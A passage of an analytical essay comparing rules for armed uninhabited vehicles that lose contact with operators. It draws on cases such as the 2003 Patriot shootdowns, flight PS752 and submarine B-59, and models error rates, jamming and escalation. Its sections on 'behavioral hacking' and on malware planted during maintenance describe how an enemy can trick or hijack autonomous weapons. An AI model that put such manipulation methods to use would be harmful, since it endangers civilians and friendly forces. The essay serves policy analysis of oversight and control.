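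The air war over Ukraine cannot settle this, because the best evidence on jamming and guidance comes from aircraft, and CSIS describes extending AI-enabled autonomy to sea and undersea vehicles as a challenge still ahead. Scharre thought that some autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully under water already, because civilians would not be present, provided that commanders strictly limited the time and area. The military advantage is greatest in a wartime patrol area that the commander knows to be clear of friendly and neutral submarines. Elsewhere, the vehicle's ability to tell one submarine from another matters as much as its freedom to attack.

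## What accidents can each rule cause?

Each of the three rules can lead to an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. The original mistake usually comes from something other than link loss, such as a faulty sensor or wrong coordinates, which are just as likely when the link works. But link loss prevents operators from noticing the first wrong attack and stopping the next one.

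### What one faulty vehicle could do

Scharre judged a weapon's risk by how likely it is to fail and by its damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before a human corrects it or it stops. Damage potential depends on the hazard of the task, the time until correction, the rate of fire, the ammunition aboard and the distance the weapon can travel. The hazard depends in part on the size of the warheads and the kind of target. For instance, a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars.

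Under all three rules, an error after link loss goes uncorrected until contact returns or the flight ends. The rules differ in how many wrong objects the vehicle may attack in that time. Suppose it carries *M* missiles, can make *r* attacks an hour with one missile each, is out of contact for *t* hours, and meets *n* wrong objects that its rule and its faulty software would let it attack. The number of wrong attacks cannot exceed the smallest of *M*, *r* × *t* and *n*.

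An aircraft that carries four missiles and can attack every 15 minutes could make two wrong attacks in half an hour without a link. After an hour it could have fired all four missiles, and its rate of fire would no longer matter. Scharre's hypothetical radar-hunting aircraft could stay airborne for much longer than an hour, so if it lost its link for a long time, only its ammunition or a small *n* would limit the harm.

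The rules work by keeping *n* small. Suppose the aircraft from the earlier example, sent to destroy one radar, has a software fault that makes it mistake civilian weather radars for military ones.

| Rule | What the faulty aircraft could attack | Most missiles it could waste or misdirect |
|---|---|---|
| Halting all attacks | Nothing | None |
| Fail-safe | Whatever it takes for the approved radar | Those assigned to that radar |
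| Fail-dangerous | The same, plus anything it mistakes for an attacker | Those assigned to the radar, plus any it may fire in self-defence |
| Fail-deadly | Any weather radar it can reach | All four |

The fail-safe limit holds only if the orders specify how many missiles to fire. If the orders are to keep attacking until the radar is destroyed, an aircraft that cannot recognise a destroyed radar may fire all four missiles at the same place. The extra risk under the fail-dangerous rule comes from mistaken self-defence, so only faults that cause false alarms of attack increase it.

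A malfunctioning vehicle can also cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, with comparing an autonomous weapon that ignores commands to a "mad guard dog". Friendly forces would have to stay out of the whole area it could reach. This problem is much worse under the fail-deadly rule, because under the fail-safe rule they know which places the vehicle may attack.

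### A hundred vehicles with the same flaw

Vehicles of one type usually run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore urged militaries to add up the damage that could be done by all the autonomous weapons of one type operating at the same time.

Suppose an air force flies 100 identical aircraft a day without a link to their operators, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault that day. The faults might be independent, as when parts wear out, or they might all come from one software flaw that an unusual condition triggers in every aircraft on the same day.

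| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty aircraft per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of a day with ten or more | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of 30 days in a row with none | Practically zero | 74% |

The averages are identical, but the shared flaw is worse for two reasons. First, if each aircraft carries four missiles and follows the fail-deadly rule, the flaw could cause 400 wrong attacks in one day, which might change the course of a war or start one. Second, the air force gets less warning. With independent faults, it has a 63 per cent chance of seeing one on the first day, and can then ground the rest of the aircraft for inspection. With the shared flaw, the air force will probably fly for a month without any sign of trouble, and it cannot recall the aircraft already in the air when the flaw appears.

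The fail-safe rule reduces this danger without removing it. The same map error could send all 100 aircraft to the wrong buildings, but if each has one approved target and one missile assigned to that target, there would be at most 100 wrong attacks.

Real flaws mostly fall between these extremes, because not every vehicle meets the triggering condition, but some come close to the worst case. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew that the date line existed, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

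People also make mistakes, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a flaw can repair it in every vehicle. They cannot repair vehicles that are out of contact, however, so those repairs have to wait until after the flight.

### When an approved target is no longer the right one

The most obvious danger of the fail-safe rule can arise without any malfunction. If a commander approves an attack on a bridge, and a bus stops on the bridge after the vehicle loses its link, the vehicle will still carry out the attack.

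In 1999, an F-15E crew over Kosovo nearly hit a church at coordinates their own air operations centre had given them. They avoided hitting it only because they could still steer their weapon away. If the link had failed just before they did so, a weapon that could finish the attack on its own would probably have hit the church.

Scharre used the case to separate three jobs that the crew were doing at once: guiding the weapon, judging whether the target was worth the harm to what looked like a church, and standing ready to stop the attack. Software already guides many weapons. Under the fail-safe rule, the vehicle keeps guiding the weapon after it loses the link, but nobody does the other two jobs.

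Planners can prevent some of these accidents by requiring the vehicle to recognise its target as well as reach the coordinates. In the Kosovo case, an instruction to abort unless the software detects a radar would probably have saved the church. This check would not protect a school bus parked beside a real radar. The software would also have to detect the bus and apply a limit that a person had set beforehand, such as aborting if any civilian vehicle is within 100 metres.

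The other two rules also let the vehicle attack approved targets, so this danger is not a reason to prefer either of them, and only halting all attacks avoids it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. According to Scharre, several things went wrong each time.

On 24 March, a Patriot battery's software misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. An electronic identification system should have marked the Tornado as friendly, but it performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The battery needed a person's approval to fire. The operator accepted the software's identification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

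The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at it and destroyed the radar. Nobody was killed.

After the Tornado shootdown, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one battery detected what seemed to be an incoming ballistic missile, but the track was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, either not knowing or having forgotten that it was in an automatic firing mode, and it fired immediately. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. When Scharre wrote, investigators still did not know why the missile had headed for that aircraft.

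Scharre says humans were in the loop for both shootdowns, but by his own account, the battery in the second fired without waiting for approval. The operator's role there was closer to supervising an autonomous weapon.

Human approval did not prevent the Tornado shootdown and the standby order did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, but people did stop firing after each one. Scharre argued that a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could halt could have gone on shooting at friendly aircraft. He thought the F/A-18 case was too unusual to recur, but that the conditions behind the Tornado case might well have recurred. His argument is speculation about a weapon that did not exist, though the F-16 incident a day after the Tornado shootdown makes it more believable.

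An uninhabited vehicle could have the same problems with misidentification, a poor identification system and false tracks. It would have no operator to trust the software too much, but the effect would be the same as having one who always agreed with it. Correcting these problems would be much harder. Patriot crews were with their equipment, and commanders could change how every battery operated within days. A vehicle that has lost its link cannot receive such a change until it lands or regains contact.

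### Flight PS752 and the rule that the operator broke

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit's operator detected what he thought was a threat and could not get an answer from his commanders. An armed vehicle is in much the same position when a new target appears after it loses contact with its operators.

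The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), a factual report rather than the final verdict, gives the following sequence of events. Its times may be off by about three seconds.

1. The unit had moved, and somebody made a mistake when realigning its system with north. Every direction on the operator's display was wrong by 107 degrees.
2. The operator detected the airliner. It was on its normal route from the airport, but his display showed a target approaching Tehran from roughly the south-west.
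3. After 25 seconds, he reported the target to the Coordination Center, but the message did not get through.
4. He classified the airliner as a threat and, 20 seconds after the failed message, fired a missile.
5. Thirty seconds later, seeing the target still flying, he fired another.

Under the unit's procedures, an operator who could not communicate with the centre and had not received a command to fire was not authorised to fire. Janes (2020) describes this as a standing order to hold fire, and notes that Iran did not explain why the message had failed. The centre had cleared the flight about 20 minutes earlier, so it might have realised that the unit was misaligned if the message had arrived.

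The evidence of lost contact is therefore one failed message and 20 seconds of silence. Iran's factual report does not establish that the operator knew the link had failed, and he may have thought the centre was slow to reply.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*, Iran's final report concluded that the unit had misidentified the airliner and that the layers of protection against such an error had failed. Canadian investigators thought that Iran had put too much blame on the operator. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the Canadian government's report of June 2021, argues that the unit's commanders should have detected such a large misalignment, and concludes that the airliner would not have been shot down if military command and control had been working properly. Garneau (2021), then Canada's foreign minister, also accused Iran of bulldozing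 the crash site when he presented the findings in *Remarks*. Neither government was neutral, since Iran was investigating its own armed forces and 63 of the passengers had booked with Canadian travel documents.

Both accounts agree that the operator needed approval to fire. This requirement was stricter than the fail-safe rule for vehicles and closer to halting all attacks. It also had the advantage of working even if nobody detected that the link had failed, because the operator was not supposed to fire without approval, whatever the reason for the silence. A supervised weapon with a 60-second time limit for link loss would have treated 20 seconds of silence as normal and could have fired.

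Software that waits for a command would have followed the rule that the operator broke, which is a point in favour of machines. But software connected to the same misaligned radar would have received the same false data. A fail-deadly rule would have permitted it to do what the operator did, and it might have fired the second missile for the same reason. The airliner was transmitting its identity normally, so software with access to those signals, or a more careful operator, might have held fire.

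Missile experts told the Canadian investigators that the operator could probably also have prevented a hit after launch by cutting off the missile's radar guidance, according to *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. He had about 18 seconds to do this with the first missile. On a vehicle without a link, only the software could have called off the shot, and only if new data had made its identification of the target less certain.

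### What an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means

A weapon that wrongly attacks a friendly force in only 1 of every 10,000 encounters may sound safe. But in a million encounters, it would make about 100 wrong attacks:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

The chance of at least one wrong attack passes 50 per cent after about 7,000 encounters. Scharre made a similar calculation and thought that a major campaign could result in hundreds of such errors.

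A million encounters is a realistic number. In Iraq in 2003, 60 Patriot batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the US Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so at least a million times, the two friendly aircraft they shot down represent an error rate of no more than 1 in 500,000. But the Patriots engaged targets only 11 times in the campaign, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft, which Army investigators called unacceptable.

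The three rules require the software to judge very different numbers of encounters. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose an air force makes 1,000 flights that lose their link, and the software gets 1 in every 10,000 judgements wrong. On each flight there is one approved target to recognise, two events that may be attacks on the aircraft, and 100 other objects that may be valid targets. The fail-safe rule requires only the first judgement, the fail-dangerous rule also requires the two about attacks, and the fail-deadly rule requires all 103. Suppose also that in 1 of every 200 approved strikes, the scene has changed so much that a person would have called off the strike.

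| Rule | Judgements by software | Expected wrong judgements | Expected strikes a person would have called off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Fail-dangerous | 3,000 | 0.3 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Fail-deadly | 103,000 | 10.3 | 5 | 15.3 |

On these assumptions, nearly all the accidents under the fail-safe rule come from outdated approvals. An air force using this rule should therefore probably spend more effort on expiry times and last-moment checks than on making good recognition software slightly better. The opposite holds for the fail-deadly rule, where most accidents come from the large number of objects the software has to judge. If each flight crossed open ocean and met one object instead of 100, the fail-deadly total would fall to 5.4.

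The error rate is the weakest part of any such calculation. Scharre quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The loss of *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later suggests that the engineers were closer. If an air force's estimate were too low by the same factor of 1,000, the 100 wrong attacks in a million encounters would become 100,000.

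### Normal accidents

Some theorists doubt that better engineering can remove this kind of risk. Under Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which Scharre applied to weapons, accidents are inevitable over a long enough time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and tight coupling means one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

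The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor. The operators were not foolish, but they had some 2,000 alarms in the control room and no way of telling which indicators to believe.

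A weapon is less tightly coupled when a person approves each shot, because one wrong attack cannot lead straight to another. Scharre compared this person to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Link loss removes the person under all three rules. Under the fail-safe rule, the list of approved targets still acts as a crude breaker, since the vehicle must stop at the end of the list. A limit on defensive shots does the same under the fail-dangerous rule. The fail-deadly rule has no breaker unless planners add one, such as a limit of one attack on an emergent target per flight.

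The theory is better at explaining accidents than at predicting how many there will be. "Over a long enough time" could mean one accident a month or one a century, and a military would reasonably accept one a century for a valuable weapon. The theory also fits some cases better than others. The false missile track and the stray missile that hit the F/A-18 look like a normal accident. The Tornado shootdown happened partly because of a weakness that the Army had seen repeatedly in training, and the PS752 shootdown partly because an operator broke a clear rule.

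Organisations can also do much better than the theory might suggest. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost only one more, which was not certified under the programme. Scharre accepted that this was impressive but doubted that many military communities in many countries could match it with autonomous weapons. One difference is that a submarine's crew can deal with faults as they appear.

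### Would people make fewer mistakes?

Supporters of automation reply that people are a poor standard of safety. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reported that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Friendly fire accounted for 17 per cent of US casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. CNA concluded that having a person pull the trigger will not by itself protect civilians.

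These figures are good reasons not to idealise human judgement, but they do not show that software would do better, because they are shares of casualties rather than error rates. If half of all civilian casualties came from misidentification, soldiers might have misidentified one person in 100 or one in 100,000, depending on how many people they identified correctly. To compare people with machines, researchers would need the number of wrong attacks per encounter for both, in similar conditions. CNA recommended that states compare the rates of inadvertent attacks, and suggested that if autonomous weapons had a lower rate, the law might favour using them as a precaution. Nobody seems to have published the data needed to make this comparison for attacks on emergent targets without a link.

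Testing could provide some evidence of how often the software makes errors. Engineers can run it through far more simulated encounters than any soldier will face, and it doesn't get tired or frightened. By the same arithmetic as for defensive fire, they would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is practical in simulation, but the result covers only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate. F-22 pilots discovered this limit when their aircraft's software failed at the International Date Line.

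CNA also wanted militaries to start with missions and places where telling targets from civilians is easier, such as air defence and underwater operations, and to learn from them before trying anything harder. Narrow tasks reduce the number of objects the software might confuse and make the tests more like the real mission. This is a fair argument for a fail-deadly rule in a few places, but it gives little support for using a vehicle that searches a populated area for anything resembling a missile launcher.

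Another of CNA's findings favours the fail-safe rule. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan did some of the critical work before anyone had to decide under pressure. Planners studied normal civilian life in an area and considered the risks to civilians before an operation began. CNA found that such measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. Choosing targets before launch similarly gives people time to study them. A frightened soldier lacks that time, as does a vehicle that meets an unlisted launcher.

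Even convincing evidence that software makes fewer wrong attacks than people on average would not rule out a shared flaw that makes many vehicles fail at once. Suppose software made half as many wrong attacks as people over ten years, but made them all in one afternoon. A commander could reasonably prefer people, because their mistakes come one at a time and leave a chance to prevent the next. The average would also come from tests and past missions, before any enemy had studied the software to find out what makes it fail.

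## How do jamming, hacking and international crises change the choice?

An enemy with a jammer can choose when a vehicle loses contact, whereas a hill or a frozen computer cuts the link by chance. An enemy who knows what the vehicle does after losing contact can also judge whether jamming is worthwhile and which tricks to try once the link is down.

### What jamming achieves against each rule

Consider again the aircraft that was sent to destroy one approved radar and meets an unlisted mobile missile launcher. Suppose its operators would approve an attack on the launcher if they could see it, but the enemy cuts the link completely with a jammer.

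| Rule | Targets the jamming protects | What the aircraft can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Halting all attacks | The radar and the launcher | Fly home |
| Fail-safe | The launcher | Destroy the radar |
| Fail-dangerous | The launcher, if its crew hold their fire | Destroy the radar and return fire |
| Fail-deadly | Neither, unless the software fails to recognise them | Destroy both |

If vehicles halt every attack when they lose contact, the enemy has the strongest reason to jam, because one transmitter can defeat a whole mission. The fail-safe rule gives the enemy less reason to jam, but a good reason to put its equipment on lorries so that planners cannot easily add it to a target list.

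Under the fail-deadly rule, jamming could leave the enemy worse off. If operators had to approve each target while in contact, jamming would take away their chance to refuse. An enemy commander with troops in a town might prefer not to jam the link, since a person watching the video might notice a hospital and refuse the strike. Jamming would still stop the aircraft from reporting what it has seen, and its operators from recalling it or giving it a better target.

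### Could the fail-deadly rule deter jamming?

Scharre accepted in a footnote that a fail-deadly design might sometimes be preferable and pose less overall risk to friendly forces. He did not say when, but one possible case is when the design would deter the enemy from jamming.

A fail-deadly rule can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of how to prevent incidents between American and Chinese uninhabited vehicles, says a rival cannot readily verify programmed rules of engagement. A government could announce a fail-deadly rule and never install it. A rival might find out by provoking a vehicle and watching its reaction, which CNAS calls collecting "stimulative intelligence", but this would also reveal how to fool the vehicle.

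The fail-deadly threat also cannot prevent link loss caused by hills, a broken antenna or the force's own jammers, and a third party who wanted a war might jam the link to trigger an attack. Soldiers under attack would probably switch on their jammers anyway, because they cannot tell which rule each approaching aircraft follows. Deterrence seems more plausible in a crisis, when commanders have time to think, but a mistaken attack could also do the most harm then.

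### Tricking a predictable vehicle

An enemy can exploit a vehicle's reactions without breaking into its computers. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking" and gives an example from the stock market. In May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. The first official report attributed the fall to a large automated sale that set off high-speed trading programs. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said he was at least significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent researchers found several causes, so the case is stronger evidence that people try to manipulate automated traders than that one person can crash a market.

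Leys imagined a military version, in which a militant group puts a targeting radar on the roof of a school and an Israeli Harpy dives into the radar. Israel would have a weaker claim to self-defence than if the group had fired rockets from the school, because the group would have used the radar to make Israel's weapon fire the first shot. The Harpy would also destroy its records when it hit, so Israel could not prove why the Harpy had attacked unless some other system had recorded the radar signal.

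How much an enemy can do with such tricks depends on the rule. Under the fail-safe rule, the enemy has to guess which targets are on the list and can mislead the vehicle only about those. Under the fail-dangerous rule, the enemy can also stage something that resembles an attack to draw fire towards a place it chooses. Under the fail-deadly rule, the enemy can use anything that resembles a valid target, anywhere the vehicle can reach. Jamming the link first makes all these tricks more likely to work, because no operator is watching who might notice something suspicious, such as a military radar on a school.

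Making the vehicle less predictable is an obvious defence, but it also weakens the operator's control. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argued that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one. Scharre, however, considered the ability to predict a weapon's behaviour to be half of effective control and the ability to correct it the other half. After link loss, the operator can only predict. A sensible compromise is to vary the vehicle's route and timing while keeping fixed limits on what it may attack.

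### When does the fail-deadly rule pay?

A simple calculation can weigh the extra genuine targets a vehicle could attack under the fail-deadly rule against the extra mistakes it would make. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

- *q* is the chance that the vehicle loses its link on a flight.
- *n* is the number of genuine emergent targets it then meets, *h* is the chance of destroying each, and *V* is the value of destroying one.
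- *m* is the number of protected or friendly objects it meets, *e* is the chance of wrongly attacking each, and *C* is the cost of one wrong attack.

The average extra value per flight of choosing the fail-deadly rule over the fail-safe rule is:

*q*(*nhV* − *meC*)

Attacks on approved targets do not appear because both rules allow them.

If the vehicle meets two genuine targets and has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each, the average gain is 1*V*. If it also passes 50 protected or friendly objects and has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly attacking each, the average harm is 0.5*C*. The fail-deadly rule then does more good than harm only if *C* is below 2*V*. Hitting a bus or a friendly aircraft would have to be less than twice as bad as destroying a launcher is good, and few commanders would agree to that. Over a nearly empty sea, where the vehicle meets the same two targets but passes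 only one protected or friendly object, the rule does more good than harm as long as *C* is below 100*V*.

The next table assumes that a wrong attack costs ten times as much as a genuine target is worth.

| Chance of link loss (*q*) | Extra value with 50 protected or friendly objects | Extra value with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.4*V* | +0.09*V* |
| 50% | −2*V* | +0.45*V* |

More frequent link loss makes both results five times as large, but it does not turn a negative result into a positive one, because *q* multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. Heavy jamming therefore makes the choice of rule more important but does not favour the fail-deadly rule, provided that the other numbers stay the same and *q* does not depend on the rule.

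Neither condition is safe against an active enemy. If deception raises the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the break-even cost falls from 2*V* to 0.4*V* in the crowded area and from 100*V* to 20*V* over the sea. If the enemy also hides half of its genuine targets, these figures fall to 0.2*V* and 10*V*. The enemy may also jam the link mostly in places full of decoys or civilians. Planners who used averages from all their flights would then underestimate the danger.

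Deterrence, by contrast, strengthens the case for the fail-deadly rule. Suppose that the rule deters enough jamming to reduce link loss from 50 per cent of flights to 20 per cent, and that operators with a working link would destroy the same genuine targets as a vehicle acting alone, but without any wrong attacks. Under the fail-safe rule, the vehicle gains 1*V* on the half of flights that keep their link, an average of 0.5*V* per flight. Under the fail-deadly rule, it gains 1*V* on every flight, but wrong attacks on the 20 per cent without a link cause an average loss of 0.1*C* per flight. The fail-deadly rule is then better if *C* is below 5*V*, compared with 2*V* without deterrence, but it is still worse if *C* is 10*V*.

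The calculation leaves out several other things. A vehicle with four missiles may waste them on decoys and have none left for a real target. The fail-deadly rule permits lethal self-defence, which might save some vehicles. An average hides the danger that a shared flaw could cause many vehicles to make the same error. And nobody has a common unit for comparing a destroyed launcher with dead civilians. The result is also very sensitive to the error rate. At 1 in 10,000, the rate in the earlier example of 1,000 flights, the break-even cost in the crowded area would be 200*V* instead of 2*V*. A commander who doesn't know the error rate when an enemy is present cannot tell whether a mission is above or below the break-even point.

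### Cutting the link to keep hackers out

Some people favour disconnecting the vehicle on purpose. If it accepts no messages after launch, nobody can send it false ones, and a force that expects skilled hackers might think this justifies losing control of the vehicle. In a 2018 article, Leys compares disconnecting the vehicle to a ship going radio silent. Leys also cites Michal Klincewicz, who writes on the ethics of these weapons and argues that software that can choose targets in the chaos of battle will be so complex that it is bound to have weaknesses.

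Scharre replied that disconnecting a vehicle blocks only one route for hackers. Malware can get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and stay inactive until after take-off. Without a link, the owners could not regain control of the vehicle or give it a new task if plans changed. He thought full autonomy might make a successful attack somewhat less likely but the possible damage far worse, and called it "a strange choice" for anyone worried about hacking. He recommended good computer security, protected links and a way to check that each command is genuine.

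Both sides could be right, depending on the figures. In an invented example, hackers succeed on 3 per cent of flights with a link, and the operators regain control after one wrong attack. Without a link, hackers succeed on 1 per cent of flights, but the vehicle fires all four of its missiles, each in a wrong attack. The average is 0.03 wrong attacks per flight with the link and 0.04 without it, so disconnection is slightly worse. If the operators regained control only after two wrong attacks, the average with the link would be 0.06, and disconnection would be better.

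Scharre's reply therefore depends on the operators being able to regain control of the vehicle, which a capable hacker would try to prevent. He recognised this problem in remotely controlled supervised weapons, where one attack on the software could both cause wrong engagements and lock the supervisors out.

His footnote is about fully autonomous weapons, but a force can cut the link without letting the vehicle choose its targets. For example, it could send a disconnected vehicle to attack one approved radar under the fail-safe rule. Malware could still alter the target list or make the vehicle ignore the rule, so a separate, simple program should enforce the limits, like the checkpoints in the American safety guidance. As a compromise, the force could also keep a link that accepts only commands to stop attacking or return home. A hacker could forge one of these commands to spoil the mission,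 but not to start a new attack.

Leys's 2018 article also describes a political reason for cutting the link to operators. In one scenario, the United States replaces its soldiers on the border between the two Koreas with robotic sentries, and South Korea starts to doubt that Washington would fight for it. To reassure South Korea, the United States could program the weapons to strike if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and to cut off all contact with American commanders at the moment of decision so that nobody could call them off. This arrangement is close to the original nuclear meaning of "fail-deadly". Leys warned that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set the weapons off.

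### When there is no war yet

In a crisis, the cost of a wrong attack, *C*, includes the risk of starting a war. If a war would cost 10,000*V* and each wrong attack had a 1 in 50 chance of starting one, *C* would rise by 200*V*. That is enough to make the fail-deadly rule a bad choice even over the nearly empty sea.

Better recognition software would not solve this problem, because correctly identifying and destroying an enemy launcher could also start the war. The value of destroying a genuine target may then be negative, which would make fail-deadly the worse rule even with an error rate of zero. Scharre similarly warned that a weapon could cause unintended escalation by attacking an otherwise legitimate target when its operators did not want a fight.

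CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, explains why soldiers may handle this better. A person can act on an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard guidance that no longer makes sense. Horowitz and Scharre thought that no AI system of the time could understand such an order. That judgement is dated, because language models have since become much better at following loosely worded instructions, although doing so is far easier in conversation than in a confrontation at sea. It is still true, as they also argued, that leaders who send out autonomous vehicles commit themselves to actions chosen beforehand and cannot change their minds once the link is lost.

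Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, considers the risk especially high between the United States and China. Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer who also wrote the 2024 CNAS study, points out that in naval missile warfare the side that lands the first effective attack usually wins. Each side therefore has a reason to strike quickly if it thinks an attack has begun. A single shot from a vehicle that has lost contact might look like the start of an attack.

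Using vehicles without crews can also calm a crisis. In another of Leys's 2018 scenarios, an American fighter and four autonomous escorts fly through disputed airspace over the South China Sea. A Chinese uninhabited aircraft comes dangerously close to the fighter, and one of the escorts rams it. Leys thought both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. He contrasted the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy submersible that December. But he expected governments to send out more patrols if no pilots were at risk, which would make such crises more frequent, though less dangerous.

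This calming effect depends on the vehicle not killing anyone. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel in front of an American MQ-9 over the Black Sea and then struck it. The MQ-9 was lost, but nobody died and the two countries did not go to war. An armed vehicle under the fail-dangerous rule might have treated the fighter's behaviour as an attack and fired at a crewed aircraft. Shugart suggests that the loss of an uninhabited vehicle can be a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Under the fail-safe rule, the owner loses a machine but can find out what happened before deciding how to respond.

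### Submarine B-59

The best-known case of a weapon out of contact in a crisis involved a crewed submarine, the Soviet B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. It was 45 °C aboard, and the officers had been unable to reach their command for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. According to Leys's 2020 note, they had nuclear torpedoes and prior authority to use them without asking Moscow, which the Americans did not know. Soviet procedure required the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, to consent to a launch, and he refused because he did not believe the submarine was under attack.

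Leys relied on a newspaper report and a 2005 article by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, and nobody can be certain what the exhausted officers said to each other. But on this account, the Soviet navy had decided before departure what the crew could do without contact. That decision resembled a fail-dangerous rule, except that the weapon was far too destructive to count as limited force.

An uninhabited submarine with ordinary torpedoes and orders to respond only to hostile acts might have done worse than Arkhipov. Its sensors would have detected real explosions nearby, and few programmers would have thought to account for explosions meant as a signal. But it would not have been hot, frightened or worried about dying, and its owners could have accepted its loss. The fail-safe rule uses this advantage by allowing the submarine to try to escape or surface, but not to fire back. Much of the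 advantage is lost under the fail-dangerous rule, because the software might misread a signal and fire.

### Weapons that miss the ceasefire

A vehicle without a link may also not receive word that a war has ended. Leys compared this to the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, when British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty.

His 2018 article gives a modern version. In a war between the United States and China, an American commander orders stealthy submersibles to sink any Chinese navy ship they meet in the South China Sea. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the two countries agree to a ceasefire, but one submersible sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans have to admit they cannot call off the rest, and China breaks off the talks. An enemy has little reason to accept a ceasefire if the other side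 cannot stop its own weapons from attacking.

"Any Chinese navy ship" is a class of targets, so the submersibles were following a fail-deadly rule. The fail-safe rule would have reduced the danger but not ended it, because a submersible with orders to sink one named cruiser could still sink it after the ceasefire, unless approval for the attack had expired.

Leys proposed two remedies in his 2020 note. The first is a "jus ad bellum switch", named after the law on when states may go to war. A very low-frequency radio signal carries too little data to control a submersible, but it could indicate whether the war is still going on. In peacetime, the submersible would fire only in response to an immediate threat. The second is a timer for vehicles that receive no signal. If 72 hours passed without confirmation that the war was continuing, the submersible would stop hunting and follow the same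 defensive rule. In the 2018 scenario, a timer that started when the satellites failed would have run out more than a week before the ceasefire.

The timer in effect replaces a fail-deadly rule with something like a fail-dangerous one, although Leys's version would also allow some shots before the enemy had fired. However, an enemy who can block the confirmation for three days can make every submersible stop hunting. Leys accepted this drawback because holding fire by mistake is neither unlawful nor likely to escalate a war. A navy that expected to lose contact for weeks would find the drawback much more serious and might set a longer timer.

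### Warning signals and weapon-free zones

Governments can also agree on measures to stop an incident from escalating. Shugart recommends a way to signal that an uninhabited vehicle has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. A vehicle that cannot reach its operators may still be able to flash lights or broadcast a short-range warning, so that nearby crews keep away and do not mistake its behaviour for a deliberate threat.

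A warning sent before a vehicle fires would also be more convincing than an excuse afterwards. In another of Leys's 2018 scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet and Russia blames a possible malfunction. Nobody can check the claim, but other governments might accept it because it gives them a reason not to retaliate. A state could still send a false warning as cover for a planned attack. Few commanders would want their vehicles to send warnings in wartime, because the enemy would learn that its jamming had worked.

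Shugart also proposes areas where uninhabited vehicles would carry no weapons, which either side could announce when tensions rose. This suits the problem well because a rival can sometimes see where a vehicle is and whether it is armed, but cannot see what its software would do after losing contact. Checking is harder when a vessel is under water or an aircraft carries its missiles inside. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects uninhabited vessels to become smaller and stealthier, which would make checking harder still.

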